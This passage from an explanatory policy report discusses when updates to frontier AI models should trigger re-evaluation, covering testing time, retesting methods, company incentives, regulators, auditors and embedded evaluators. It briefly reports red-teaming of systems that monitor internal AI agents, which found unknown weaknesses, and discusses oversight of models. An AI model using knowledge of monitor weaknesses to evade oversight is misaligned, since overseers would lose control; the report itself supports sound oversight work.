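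Counting all changes since the company wrote its justification would follow the Code more closely, because the duty applies when that justification no longer holds. The six-monthly report also helps catch gradual changes, since a model is exempt as unchanged only if it has stayed the same since the last report. But the report covers only a company's most capable models, so a popular mid-sized model could change gradually for longer.

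### A month of testing and a month between releases

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and 3.8 Flash in September. At that pace, a company that ran a full assessment of twenty business days on each update would hardly finish one before starting the next.

Outside evaluators usually get much less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that they had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

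Longer evaluations have a different problem, because the company may change the model so much over 20 days that the results no longer apply to the version it releases. The exact-configuration rule then works only if the company stops changing the model for a month. It is more practical to test an early checkpoint at length and the final one briefly, using the long test as the baseline. The reliability of this approach depends on how well the short test detects differences between the two checkpoints.

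The same paper suggests that the lightest form of outside access may be enough for a minor update. Evaluators could send requests and read the answers, but would receive little information about the model. This would save time, but if the company decides which updates are minor, it also decides how closely outsiders can examine the model.

Automated tests cost far less than a month of expert work. Most of the time in a full assessment goes into work that software can't easily do, such as designing tests, drawing out the model's best performance and running trials with people. A company can reuse much of this. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* lists several ways to reduce the cost of retesting:

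- **Version pinning** keeps a use tied to the tested build.
- **Change logs** record what each update altered.
- **Regression tests** repeat a fixed set of tasks after each update.
- **Rotated holdouts** replace the hidden test questions regularly, so that models can't learn them.
- **Shadow evaluation** runs the new version alongside the old one without acting on its answers.

According to the paper, if a model changes too fast even for this, the proposed use may be impractical, and evidence about an earlier model still doesn't apply by default.

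OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the burden of slower development. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as running the monitored models.

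Additional evaluations in those weeks confirmed the suspected classification of GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyberattack, and OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. A leading company can evidently accept delays of several weeks for its most capable model, at least after a serious incident, but it is much less likely to accept them for every routine update.

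### Who decides that a change is material

A company that calls a change material immediately faces a delay and extra work for its staff. If it wrongly calls the change immaterial, it faces consequences only if something goes wrong and somebody traces the harm to the update. Let D be the cost of the delay, F the cost of being caught and p the chance of being caught. A company that considered only its own costs would retest when pF > D. If p is 1 in 50, it would retest only if being caught cost more than 50 times as much as the delay. People at AI companies do care about more than this, but the incentive is a good reason not to leave the decision to the team with the release deadline.

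At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The Code encourages a similar separation. A company can meet the Code's requirements on responsibility by having a senior executive who monitors risk management but does not run research or products, with a board committee or independent body overseeing the process. That executive is better placed to call a change material, but still works for the company.

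The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) points out that companies under the Code choose their own acceptable level of risk. They must choose it in advance, which stops them from adjusting it before a release. Requiring companies to define a "material" change in numbers would likewise stop them from adjusting that definition before a release.

A company that treats a new model as similarly safe can skip outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its Model Report. It still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office, whose capacity to check may be limited. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Even 100 staff would be only about 7 to 20 people for each of the 5 to 15 companies they had in mind.

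Regulators could take a larger role. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that regulators in nuclear power, offshore oil and gas, and rail must approve a safety case before granting a licence. It also warns that these reviews depend on judgement, so weak cases can pass, and that regulators may come to rely on the industry for expertise. Approving every AI update this way would be too slow. A regulator could instead approve the list of conditions once and check later whether the company followed it.

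*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* relies more on public notice. It defines a material change as one that significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. Its example is a model that bases its decisions mainly on people's work history and, after retraining, uses medical evidence instead. The agency would have to update its file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effect. Notice gives outsiders a chance to object, but only to changes the agency has identified as material.

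Auditors could check the others. According to Charnock and colleagues, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have their compliance independently audited every year. An annual audit is too infrequent to approve monthly updates, but an auditor could retest a random sample of those the company called immaterial. If the company had mislabelled 3 of 20 such updates and the auditor retested 5, the chance of finding at least one would be 60%. The company would have to keep the old versions and a complete log for this to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers often change their systems without giving outsiders early access. It describes a service called stampr-AI that monitors a model's "fingerprint" for changes, which could reveal updates missing from the log.

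Embedded evaluators would learn about changes sooner. These are independent testers with access similar to an employee's, usually working in the company's offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. There had already been two short trials. In March, one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

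Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Evaluators who can see training records and intermediate checkpoints could judge updates, including unannounced ones, from much the same evidence that the company's own staff have.

However, their proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally and leaves tests of the final checkpoint to remote evaluators. Embedded and remote evaluators would have to share what they learn, or an embedded evaluator might know that a model had changed while a remote one kept relying on the old results. Evaluators would take unresolved concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and in the most serious cases to a government body. The commitments are voluntary, so the company can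 still restrict what its evaluators see unless a law or contract guarantees access.
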